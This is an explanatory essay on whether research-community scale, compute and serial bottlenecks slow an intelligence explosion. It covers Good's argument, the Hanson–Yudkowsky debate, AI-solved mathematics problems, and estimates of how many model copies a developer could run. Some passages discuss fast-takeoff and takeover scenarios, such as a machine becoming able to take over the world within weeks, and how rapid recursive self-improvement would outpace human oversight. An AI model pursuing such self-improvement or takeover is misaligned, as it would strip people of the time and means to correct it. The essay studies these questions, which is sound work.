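# Can one machine out-think thousands of researchers? Whether hardware and software limits slow the arrival of superhuman AI

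## What is the argument, and what does it try to show?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress fit into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, and people have argued ever since about whether such a period could come. One common objection starts from the fact that thousands of people at companies and universities work in parallel to improve AI, with support from chip makers and toolmakers. A machine that thought as well as a person would add only one more researcher to those thousands. Even a much cleverer machine would have to wait for factories to make new chips and for new software to be trained and tested. Most people who make this argument expect superhuman AI to arrive eventually, but doubt that it will arrive in a sudden leap.

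If AI improves gradually, people can study each generation of systems and fix what goes wrong before the next one appears. An intelligence explosion would take away most of that time. Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), argue that preliminary evidence points to a real possibility of one, and that governments should prepare before it starts because events would outpace normal policymaking. The paper's twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

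### How AI systems get better

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. The developer first has the network predict text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the numbers after each error. Later stages build particular skills. In mathematics and programming, much of the recent gain has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Salvaggio (2026) describes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In this method, the model attempts a problem whose answer a computer can check, and if it succeeds, the next stage of training makes that sort of text more likely.

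Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training it. The numbers set in training stay fixed while the model works. A developer can run many copies at once, each on a different task.

All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation that the available chips can do. A company has to divide its compute between training models, running them and testing ideas. Testing can use a lot of it, because a researcher who suspects that a change to the network will help has to train models with and without it, usually small ones at first, then check whether the gain remains at full size. A full-size training run can take three months or more.

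AI progress comes from hardware and software. Hardware advances mean better chips or more of them. Software advances cover nearly everything else. Chan and colleagues include better algorithms, data and code, as well as better management of research projects. All of these get more capability from the same chips.

The companies that build the most capable models employ thousands of researchers, and many more people design chips, run chip factories, write programming tools and publish results that anyone can use. AI systems now do part of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only one part of research, and the company estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision.

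### Good's argument for an explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. It could therefore design a machine better than any that people could design, and better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and the process could repeat until human intelligence was far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

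Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. Nobody did, but that hardly weakens his argument, which is about what would follow if the machine existed.

A stronger objection is that Good compared his machine with any single person, but no single person designs a modern AI system or chip. A machine could be a better designer than anyone alive and still get less done in a year than a whole industry. Some later writers use a more demanding comparison. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The objection concerns the gap in ability between Good's machine and those systems.

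Good's steps also include no claim about speed. A machine that needed ten years to design its successor would fit all of them. An explosion requires the further assumptions that successors come quickly, and that each takes less time to produce than the last or brings a larger gain.

The loop in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the idea, asks what the "self" is. At present, a model works with people and other copies of itself to train a successor, rather than rewriting its own parameters. The "self" that improves is therefore the whole process of producing models, including chips, data and human judgement about which ideas to test. If one part of that process stays slow, it may hold back the rest.

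Most recent work separates a software loop from a hardware loop. In the software loop, the stock of chips stays fixed while better AI supplies more labour for AI research, which produces better software and therefore better AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, simulates this loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* concludes that once AI can do all of this research, the loop could plausibly make progress accelerate even if hardware never improved. In the hardware loop, AI helps people design better chips or build more of them, and those chips then train and run better AI.

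The two loops run at very different speeds. A developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, but Chan and colleagues note that improved hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used.

### The argument against a sudden jump

Sceptics have put their case in several ways. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. The present rate of progress in AI is the work of thousands of people.
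2. A machine that reaches human level adds about one researcher's work to theirs.
3. To change the pace much, a machine must therefore outdo the whole group.
4. Improvements need changes to hardware or software, which take calendar time and grow harder as the easy ones run out.
5. So superhuman intelligence arrives gradually.

Three writers did much to shape the argument. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated it at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), asks on his blog Overcoming Bias how one small project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall held that a young AI would do better to specialise and buy everything else on the market, because it could not keep up alone with technology that everyone else was improving. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam pointed to Intel,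 where tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors work on designing better processors, yet the result has been the steady progress of Moore's law rather than runaway growth. He also offered a calculation to show that the gains from a machine's self-improvement could dwindle.

The step from the first two premises to the third is mostly arithmetic. Suppose two thousand equally good researchers work on a problem, and a machine as good as one of them joins. The group's labour grows by 0.05%, too little to notice. To double the group's labour, the machine would have to contribute as much as all two thousand people. Even that might not double the pace of progress, since researchers who work in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's efforts. On these assumptions, the day a machine first matches a good researcher is not a turning point for the field, though it may be one for philosophy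 or the labour market.

Premise 4 combines two separate claims. The first is that some work consists of serial steps, which cannot start until earlier ones have finished, so adding workers does not shorten the wait. For example, a laboratory cannot study a finished model before the training run ends. If such steps made every generation of AI take a year, no amount of cleverness would produce two generations in a year, though each could still be a very large improvement on the last.

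The other claim is that each improvement takes more work than the last, so a research force of constant size slows down even if nothing forces it to wait. In many fields, from computer hardware to agriculture and drug development, people have needed more and more research labour to keep progress at the same rate.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is a recent version of the waiting claim that focuses on coordination. It proposes that the research effort a field can use is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs to research or the technology for dividing the work, carrying it out, coordinating it and combining the results. On this account, a field with a million willing researchers but tools for organising only ten thousand gets roughly ten thousand researchers' worth of progress. Epoch AI presents this as a limit of today's tools, not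 necessarily a hard physical one. Better technology can raise it, and one example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

### Impossible, later, or without a jump

The argument allows that superhuman AI may eventually exist. Premise 3 states what a machine would have to achieve to change the pace, without ruling out that one will. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that he has always found it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at pretty much all mental tasks. An argument that superhuman AI is impossible would need other grounds, perhaps the nature of minds or the limits of physics, which don't depend on how many people work on AI.

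The remaining two claims concern when superhuman AI arrives and how suddenly. The first is that it arrives later than one might expect from Good's argument, because making chips, training models and solving hard problems all take time. The second is that it arrives without a sudden jump, as a continuation of the progress people have already been watching. Delay and smoothness are easy to confuse because the same obstacles can cause both, but either can occur without the other. If one part of research could not be automated for twenty years, and progress then sped up sharply once a machine mastered it, superhuman AI would come late and suddenly. If progress instead held at its present rate and carried AI past the best human experts before 2030, superhuman AI would come early and without a jump.

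"Sudden" can also refer to different timescales. According to Hanson, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Hanson himself disputes a scenario in which a machine goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world. Chan and colleagues describe an explosion that compresses years of advances into months or less. An argument could rule out a takeover within weeks and still leave much of this range possible.

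Hanson's doubt is also limited to a *local* explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources pulls away from everybody else. He grants that smarter machines may greatly increase the growth rate of the whole economy. Even if he is right about the lone project, an intelligence explosion that compresses years of progress into months could still happen if every AI company sped up together.

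### Where the replies strike

Proponents of an intelligence explosion mostly accept that thousands of people produce today's progress, and they use this claim in their own argument. Chan and colleagues observe that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. They offer this as a reason to think that a far larger and faster workforce could speed progress up.

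They mainly attack premise 2, the claim that a human-level machine adds one researcher's work. A developer who has trained one such model can run many copies of it, and each copy might think faster than a person does. If so, premise 3 is still true but no longer reassuring, because the machine that has to outdo the group of researchers could be many copies working at once.

They have a reply to each half of premise 4. On waiting, they answer that the software loop needs no new factories and can run on chips that companies already own. On difficulty, they answer that harder problems slow a field down only if the difficulty grows faster than the labour, and that labour also grows in a self-improvement loop. Sceptics can respond that more labour is of limited use without more compute for experiments, and that some tasks may resist automation or take a fixed time however many copies of the AI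 work on them. Chan and colleagues list all of these as frictions. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say that direct evidence on slow processes, such as training runs, is lacking.

The sceptic's premises are also slightly in tension. Premise 1 suggests that researchers' labour sets the pace of progress, in which case a large increase in machine labour should matter a great deal. But if chips and waiting times set the pace, it hardly matters whether one machine can out-think thousands of people, and the argument rests almost entirely on premise 4.

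## Is a research community smarter than any single mind could be?

Sceptics argue that a machine must outdo the whole research community, meaning everyone whose combined work advances AI, before it can change the pace of progress much. One sufficiently clever machine might do that if people's ability comes mostly from individual intelligence. But if it comes mostly from dividing work, trading and building on other people's results, a machine could be cleverer than anyone alive and still make little difference.

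### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from the group. In his view, most innovation arrives in small pieces, spread over many firms that copy and buy from each other, and single great discoveries account for little of the total. So he doubts that one small project could out-innovate everyone else, since it could not count on a single brilliant idea.

In the opening posts of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson illustrated this with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools often improve each other, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counts at most three in human history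 that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real example to UberTool that Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. The team used its own tools to make better ones, as UberTool would, and had a head start of many years, but it did not become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

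One team that ran out of money is weak evidence for a general law. Yudkowsky also had a different explanation, which he called recursivity, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents but did not change his team's brains, whereas an AI system that improves AI changes the thing doing the thinking. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the concept and did not see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human teams with tools do.

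Hanson also listed conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap is wide when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when firms need inputs from each other, or when information leaks and rivals can copy the leader. He thinks leaks are the main reason the winners in farming and industry were less dominant than the winner at the origin of life, where one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals.

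### Specialising and trading

Magnus Vinding reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of the word "intelligence" in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, which Kaj Sotala summarizes in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017). Vinding argues that when people talk about intelligence, they mostly care about the ability to achieve goals. That ability depends on tools in a broad sense, including the brain's skills, the hand's grip, language, machines and the economy. Nobody could make a laptop or even a pencil alone.

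Vinding compares people with chimpanzees to show how much of human ability lies outside the individual. A lone human without inherited knowledge is hardly more capable than a lone chimpanzee, he writes, and a tribe of thirty humans rules the Earth about as little as a tribe of thirty chimpanzees. Humans stand apart because they accumulate information, above all through language, and millions of them cooperate in doing so. Building a machine that matches one person would therefore matter less than it seems. To replace humanity, a machine would need the abilities of human society, and the easiest way to get them would be to work with that society.

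J. Storrs Hall argues on economic grounds that a young AI should specialise and trade, just as a surgeon gains more by operating than by baking her own bread. Sotala reports that Hall expected many fast-thinking AIs, once connected, to trade mostly with each other. If an AI ran a thousand times as fast as a person, a job that took it an hour would take a human about six weeks. Hall still thought progress could become rapid, and sketched a community of AIs that grows from 30,000 human equivalents to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. His argument counts against a lone machine that does everything for itself, but not against rapid progress by a community of machines.

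Vinding also expects AIs to depend on people for a long time because much of what keeps an economy running is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. Sotala finds this argument less convincing than it once was, because tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which AI was already getting good at in 2017. He points to a DeepMind system that improved the efficiency of power use in Google's data centres by 15 percent, although engineers had already tuned them closely. Companies also have a motive to install more sensors and record more data once AI can make use of the data. Tacit knowledge is probably less of an obstacle in AI research than on an oil rig, because so much of the work already exists as code, logs and messages.

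### Chimpanzees and conversation

Yudkowsky uses the same animals to argue the opposite. A human brain is about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, and only a few million years of evolution separate the two species. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and no number of chimpanzees working together could have got there. A fairly modest change in the individual brain achieved more than any increase in the number of brains could have. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the next such change, in a machine, should achieve less.

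Vinding would answer that the change worked only through society. That seems right, but it only partly supports the sceptic. Chimpanzees also live in groups, and they do not build up a science. The capacity for language belongs to individual brains, even if it is useful only when many people have it. Vinding's point does undermine the idea that a cleverer individual would quickly achieve much alone, since people with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years without writing. But an AI would not have to wait that long, as Vadim Kosoy noted in a comment on Sotala's post, because it would start with the knowledge humanity has already accumulated.

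Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, extend the social reading to all of history. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit rather than a better brain. Writing and bureaucracy, for instance, let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the wider economy, but the system he served could still manage the grain. Evans and colleagues conclude that the picture of a single mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They still expect an intelligence explosion, with billions of people and far more AI agents taking part. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools as it goes.)

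Yudkowsky's other reply is that people exchange thoughts badly. A mathematician who has spent ten years developing a feel for a problem can put only part of that feel into words, and a colleague has to rebuild the rest. A thousand researchers can therefore do much less than one mind with a thousand times the capacity. Kosoy similarly argued that a society's abilities grow far more slowly than its size, because they are limited by communication and coordination. Vinding relied on the same fact. Knowledge that stays in people's heads makes a community hard to replace, but it also makes the community inefficient, and a machine that could share what it learned more directly could do better.

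### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which help clarify what the two sides disagree about. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds whose combined performance in many general fields far exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than other animals.

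Collective ability helps most when people can split a problem into parts and solve them separately. If one mind must hold many connected ideas at once to solve it, adding more ordinary minds may not help at all. Hanson and Vinding in effect assume that technological progress consists mostly of problems that can be divided. Yudkowsky assumes that the quality of the minds matters more than their number, and his comparison with chimpanzees is meant to support this.

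*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) relies on a mathematical theorem that favors groups. Lu Hong and Scott Page proved in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a group picked at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers beats a group of the best individuals. Their model treats a problem as a landscape in which higher points are better solutions. Each solver has a few methods for moving uphill and gets stuck where none of them works. When one member of a group is stuck, the next takes over from that point, so the group stops only where every member is stuck. The group of the best individuals does worse because its members tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places.

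The theorem's result depends heavily on those conditions, one of which is that somebody in the pool can improve any solution short of the best. The theorem also doesn't rule out a very capable single mind, since one that had mastered every member's methods would get stuck only where the whole group does. Keith Carne, a retired Cambridge mathematician who spoke to Mint for *Zero-sum game?*, thinks AI already has something like this advantage, because a computer can look at how twenty mathematicians approached a problem and gain an edge over all twenty.

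Diversity also protects a field from settling on the wrong answer. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved correct in the 1980s. Many copies of one AI model might lack such dissenters because they all have the same training. Singer and Garzino Demo see this as a reason to build varied teams of AI agents. If they are right, AI systems could also gain the advantages of a diverse group.

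### Kasparov against the World

A chess game is often cited as evidence that an individual can out-think a group. In 1999 world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move, and the most popular choice was played. Four young players, including the American Irina Krush, recommended moves, and participants shared their analysis on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

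Kasparov beat a crowd of tens of thousands at chess, but he said that he had never put so much effort into a game. Hardly any of his opponents could have troubled him alone. Discussion and advice helped the crowd play far better than its typical member could have.

Voting is also a poor model of research, because it gives a beginner's choice the same weight as an expert's and selects one complete move instead of combining partial findings. A mathematician with a correct proof does not need a majority. The World played best when it worked more like a research group, with Krush and others on the forum building a shared analysis. Late in the game, her recommendation for one move did not reach the website in time, and the voters chose another that hastened their defeat. Chess also makes it hard for a crowd to divide the work, because there is only one game and the moves come one after another,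 whereas a research community can follow a hundred leads at once and keep the one that succeeds.

### A ninety-year-old problem in 88 hours

Mathematics offers a better test because people and machines work on the same questions and a computer can check the answers. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for the answer in 2000. OpenAI's system proved that a singularity can form, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth.

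OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company launched groups of agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and several easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later it collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared his team's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different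 groups".

The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

It is hard to call this the work of a single mind. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time human work at 2,000 hours a year, though the true figure is probably lower because agents joined along the way. By the same arithmetic, the earlier result on fluids without viscosity took 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. One company did overtake the world's specialists on a problem they had failed to solve for generations, but it used something that resembled a research community, with rival approaches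 and members who carried news between groups.

The agents also communicated in text, as people do, rather than transferring ideas directly. Their advantage in communicating came from speed and stamina, and perhaps from their shared training.

Even a single agent may reason somewhat like a group. Evans and colleagues describe experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their thinking before they answer. The written reasoning often resembles a debate, with different voices that question and correct each other, although nobody had trained the models to do this. The models did better on hard problems when the researchers strengthened this pattern. Such text may suggest that one mind can reproduce part of what makes groups useful, but it does not show that several minds are present.

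### What the mathematicians had already done

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the AI system relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most specialists were using computers to simulate fluids and then proving that the errors did not matter. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers, so that their combination produced a singularity. By 2023 they had made this work for fluids without viscosity, but only with an irregular force. The prize problem required a smooth force, and the AI system supplied that step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

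OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI models to solve closely related problems and announced their results twelve hours before OpenAI did. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it can help a competitor by revealing which problems have become solvable. Hanson had listed such leaks among the things that stop one project from getting far ahead of the others.

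The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture followed in November. It concerns formulas that take many yes-or-no inputs and give an output between 0 and 1. Roughly, if the output varies a good deal, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, and that influence can shrink only moderately as the formula grows more complex. The conjecture implies that, on most random data, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that a startup called Physical Superintelligence ran its research system on an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day.

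Human researchers had also been closing in on this problem. Scott Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis, recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that experts and graduate students had built whole research programmes around it and proved many special cases. Four researchers proved one of those cases as recently as August. After the startup shared its proof with them, they explained it in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which links each of the proof's four main steps to earlier mathematics. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. He does not know how much of the credit belongs to the startup's system and how much to the model inside it. The startup is a small example of Hall's advice, since it specialised and used another company's model instead of building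 one.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes how Matt Zaremsky's group had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a problem in algebra, and was making about one breakthrough a year when the release overtook it. In cases like these, AI did the last years of work on a human project in hours or days.

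But at least one result is hard to explain as the completion of work that people had nearly finished. For more than fifty years, researchers have asked how fast a computer can multiply two square tables of numbers. The number of operations grows as the width of the table raised to some power. The school method gives a power of 3, and Volker Strassen showed in the 1960s that a lower one was possible. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible power is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson was surprised that the system could prove the power must be above 2 at all. He had never expected this to be much easier than the P versus NP problem, the most famous open question in his field.

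These successes are not a random sample of the problems that AI systems tried. In September, OpenAI's agents attempted all the open Millennium problems and solved one. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had also tried his own conjecture, and was surprised not to find it among the October results. More than one laboratory has also had such successes. That November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The cases are strong evidence that machines can outperform a whole community of specialists on particular hard problems, but much weaker evidence that one machine can do without the community or that one project can get far ahead of its rivals.

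### Who asks the questions?

In all these cases, people had chosen the problem long before. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks choosing the problem is a large part of the work. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published two weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, he compares proof with the arithmetic that once filled mathematicians' days. Mathematics continued after machines took over the arithmetic.

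Ord's argument starts from the number of possible questions. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but picked statements at random, would not reach an interesting one before the stars burnt out. Ord also points out that a theorem consists of a yes-or-no question and its answer. The answer adds at most one bit of information, and the rest is already in the question. This measures the length of a statement rather than the effort of proving it, so it doesn't show that asking is harder than proving. It does show how much information the Clay Institute had given OpenAI's agents by posing the question.

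Ord values the opening of new fields even more. Probability theory let people ask questions they could not have stated before, and the ancient Greeks could have understood its basic ideas if anyone had thought of them. He found very little evidence for or against AI systems being able to do this kind of work, and he allowed that they might learn it very quickly. A community spread over many subjects and generations has at least shown that it can open new fields.

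The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts Ord's description but draws a different conclusion. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he points out that AI solved a Millennium problem without having shown a talent for asking deep questions, and argues that AI research needs that talent less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often only a means to it, whereas AI companies mainly want training methods that produce better models for the same money, even if nobody understands why they work. He thinks much of their progress has come from persistence and from combining existing ideas, which is what AI systems did so well in mathematics.

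Patel is probably right about improvements to existing methods, where researchers already know to ask whether a change makes the model better. Whether Patel is right about a wholly new approach to building AI is less clear, because somebody must first think of something worth trying. AI research also differs from mathematics in how ideas are tested. OpenAI's agents could check their mathematics by reasoning, and Lean confirmed the finished proof in less than a day, whereas an agent with a promising idea for training a model has to train one to find out whether the idea works.

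## Can one machine become thousands of researchers?

A developer can run many copies of a trained model at once, without having to build and teach each one separately. This is why Premise 2 of the sceptic's argument is wrong that a human-level machine would add only one more researcher.

The science-fiction writer William Hertling made this reply to Ramez Naam in 2014, using chess as his example. The world has perhaps a few thousand very strong human players, but the best chess program can run on millions of ordinary computers, so machines have far more total chess-playing capacity. Hertling thought general AI would take longer to spread, because the first human-level system might need 10,000 computers, which would leave few for a second copy. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, the same system would fit on 100 computers after ten years and on one after twenty.

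Hertling's first machine would therefore have been a lone researcher for years. Modern AI is different because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. By the time a human-level model exists, its developer probably already has enough chips to run a great many copies.

### From a training run to a workforce

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model with N adjustable numbers, or parameters, needs about 2N operations, two for each parameter. Training takes about three times as many, or 6N per token, because the chips must also calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

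Suppose the developer finishes training the model and uses the same chips to run it. In the time that training took, the chips can perform another 6ND operations. Each new token takes 2N operations, so they can produce 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens. The number of parameters, N, cancels out. A larger model needs more operations per token, but the developer also needed more chips to train it in the same time.

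If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could then produce 30 trillion tokens every 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. That is enough for about 350,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each. Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought on one rough measure. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Forethought similarly estimated in March 2025 that the compute behind a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies at about ten words a second.

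The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| No change | 350,000 copies |
| The model trains on 100 trillion tokens in the same 100 days | 3.5 million copies |
| Each copy writes 100 tokens a second | 35,000 copies, each ten times as fast |
| The chips are a quarter as efficient at writing text as at training | About 87,000 copies |
| Each task takes 100 times as many tokens | 350,000 copies that do the work of 3,500 |
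| Each task takes 1,000 times as many tokens | 350,000 copies that do the work of 350 |

The amount of training data matters because developers tend to increase it as they build larger models. Under the usual rule, a developer with a hundred times as much training compute makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data. The training chips can then run about ten times as many copies.

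Running copies uses chips less efficiently than training does, which reduces the number of copies that can run. During training, chips can process many tokens together, but a copy has to write its tokens one after another, and the chips sit idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models reach only 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed. Developers can recover some of this loss. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* mentions storing the model's numbers less precisely, and distillation, which trains a cheaper model to imitate an expensive one.

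Longer reasoning could shrink the workforce most. Many recent models do better on hard problems when they write out more thinking first, and a model might reach human level only by thinking at great length. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a new ability depends on a hundred times more compute per task, the developer can run only 1 percent as many tasks at once. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also expects fewer copies and a higher cost. In an extreme case Forethought considers, a model needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking, so ten million copies do only as much work as a few thousand experts.

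On that assumption, the sceptic's premise is nearly right, at least at first. In the last row of the table, the whole training cluster amounts to 350 researchers, fewer than a large AI company employs. But Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. At those rates, a thousandfold penalty would disappear in between one year and a little over three.

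A developer may still choose to pay for longer thinking. *TasteVal* (2026) measured research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, by how much compute an AI researcher's improvements would save. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 did better the more tokens it used. A version set up to think beyond the usual maximum was 1.38 times as compute-efficient and cost 53 percent more, but the margin of error ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

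### Millions of researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Their supplement starts from all the compute that OpenAI has for running models, which they think can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, compared with 300 billion for the cluster in the example above.

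Chan and colleagues then divide by the number of tokens that a day of research takes. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing by that number gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day's work. If one GPT-5 token equals one token of human thought, the estimate is 80 million workers. If the conversion is based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that people had been timed on, the estimate is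 2.4 to 24 million. An older method, which compares OpenAI's compute with a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, gives only about 100,000.

Even 100,000 copies would far outnumber the thousands of researchers at the leading companies. They might not outnumber the whole research community, since Forethought estimates that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some form of AI software research. But most of those people don't work on the most capable models, while a company could assign all its copies to that work.

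The 500,000-token figure is probably the weakest number in the estimate by Chan and colleagues. It counts the tokens models wrote during a run, which may be fewer than they would need to match an expert's day of work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that models tested on the same benchmark in 2024 beat human experts over two hours but fell short over eight. Those tokens therefore produced less than a full day of expert research.

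Chan and colleagues deal with this by assuming that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. If the first ones need a hundred times more tokens, the range becomes 20,000 to 2 million researchers, still more than any AI company employs. If they need a thousand times more, the low end falls to 2,000, which only matches a large company's staff.

### No training period

Copies have other advantages over new employees. A developer can use the same chips to run fewer, faster copies, which helps with steps that must be done in order. Adding chips speeds up a single copy only so far, because each token depends on the ones before it. Copies can also work 168 hours a week instead of 40. The estimates in millions already include this, since they divide a full day's tokens by the tokens in one working day.

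New copies also need no education. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that they can start with the same trained weights and background information, then share code and experiment logs without years of onboarding. He expects this to cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He adds that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a competitor, as human researchers often are.

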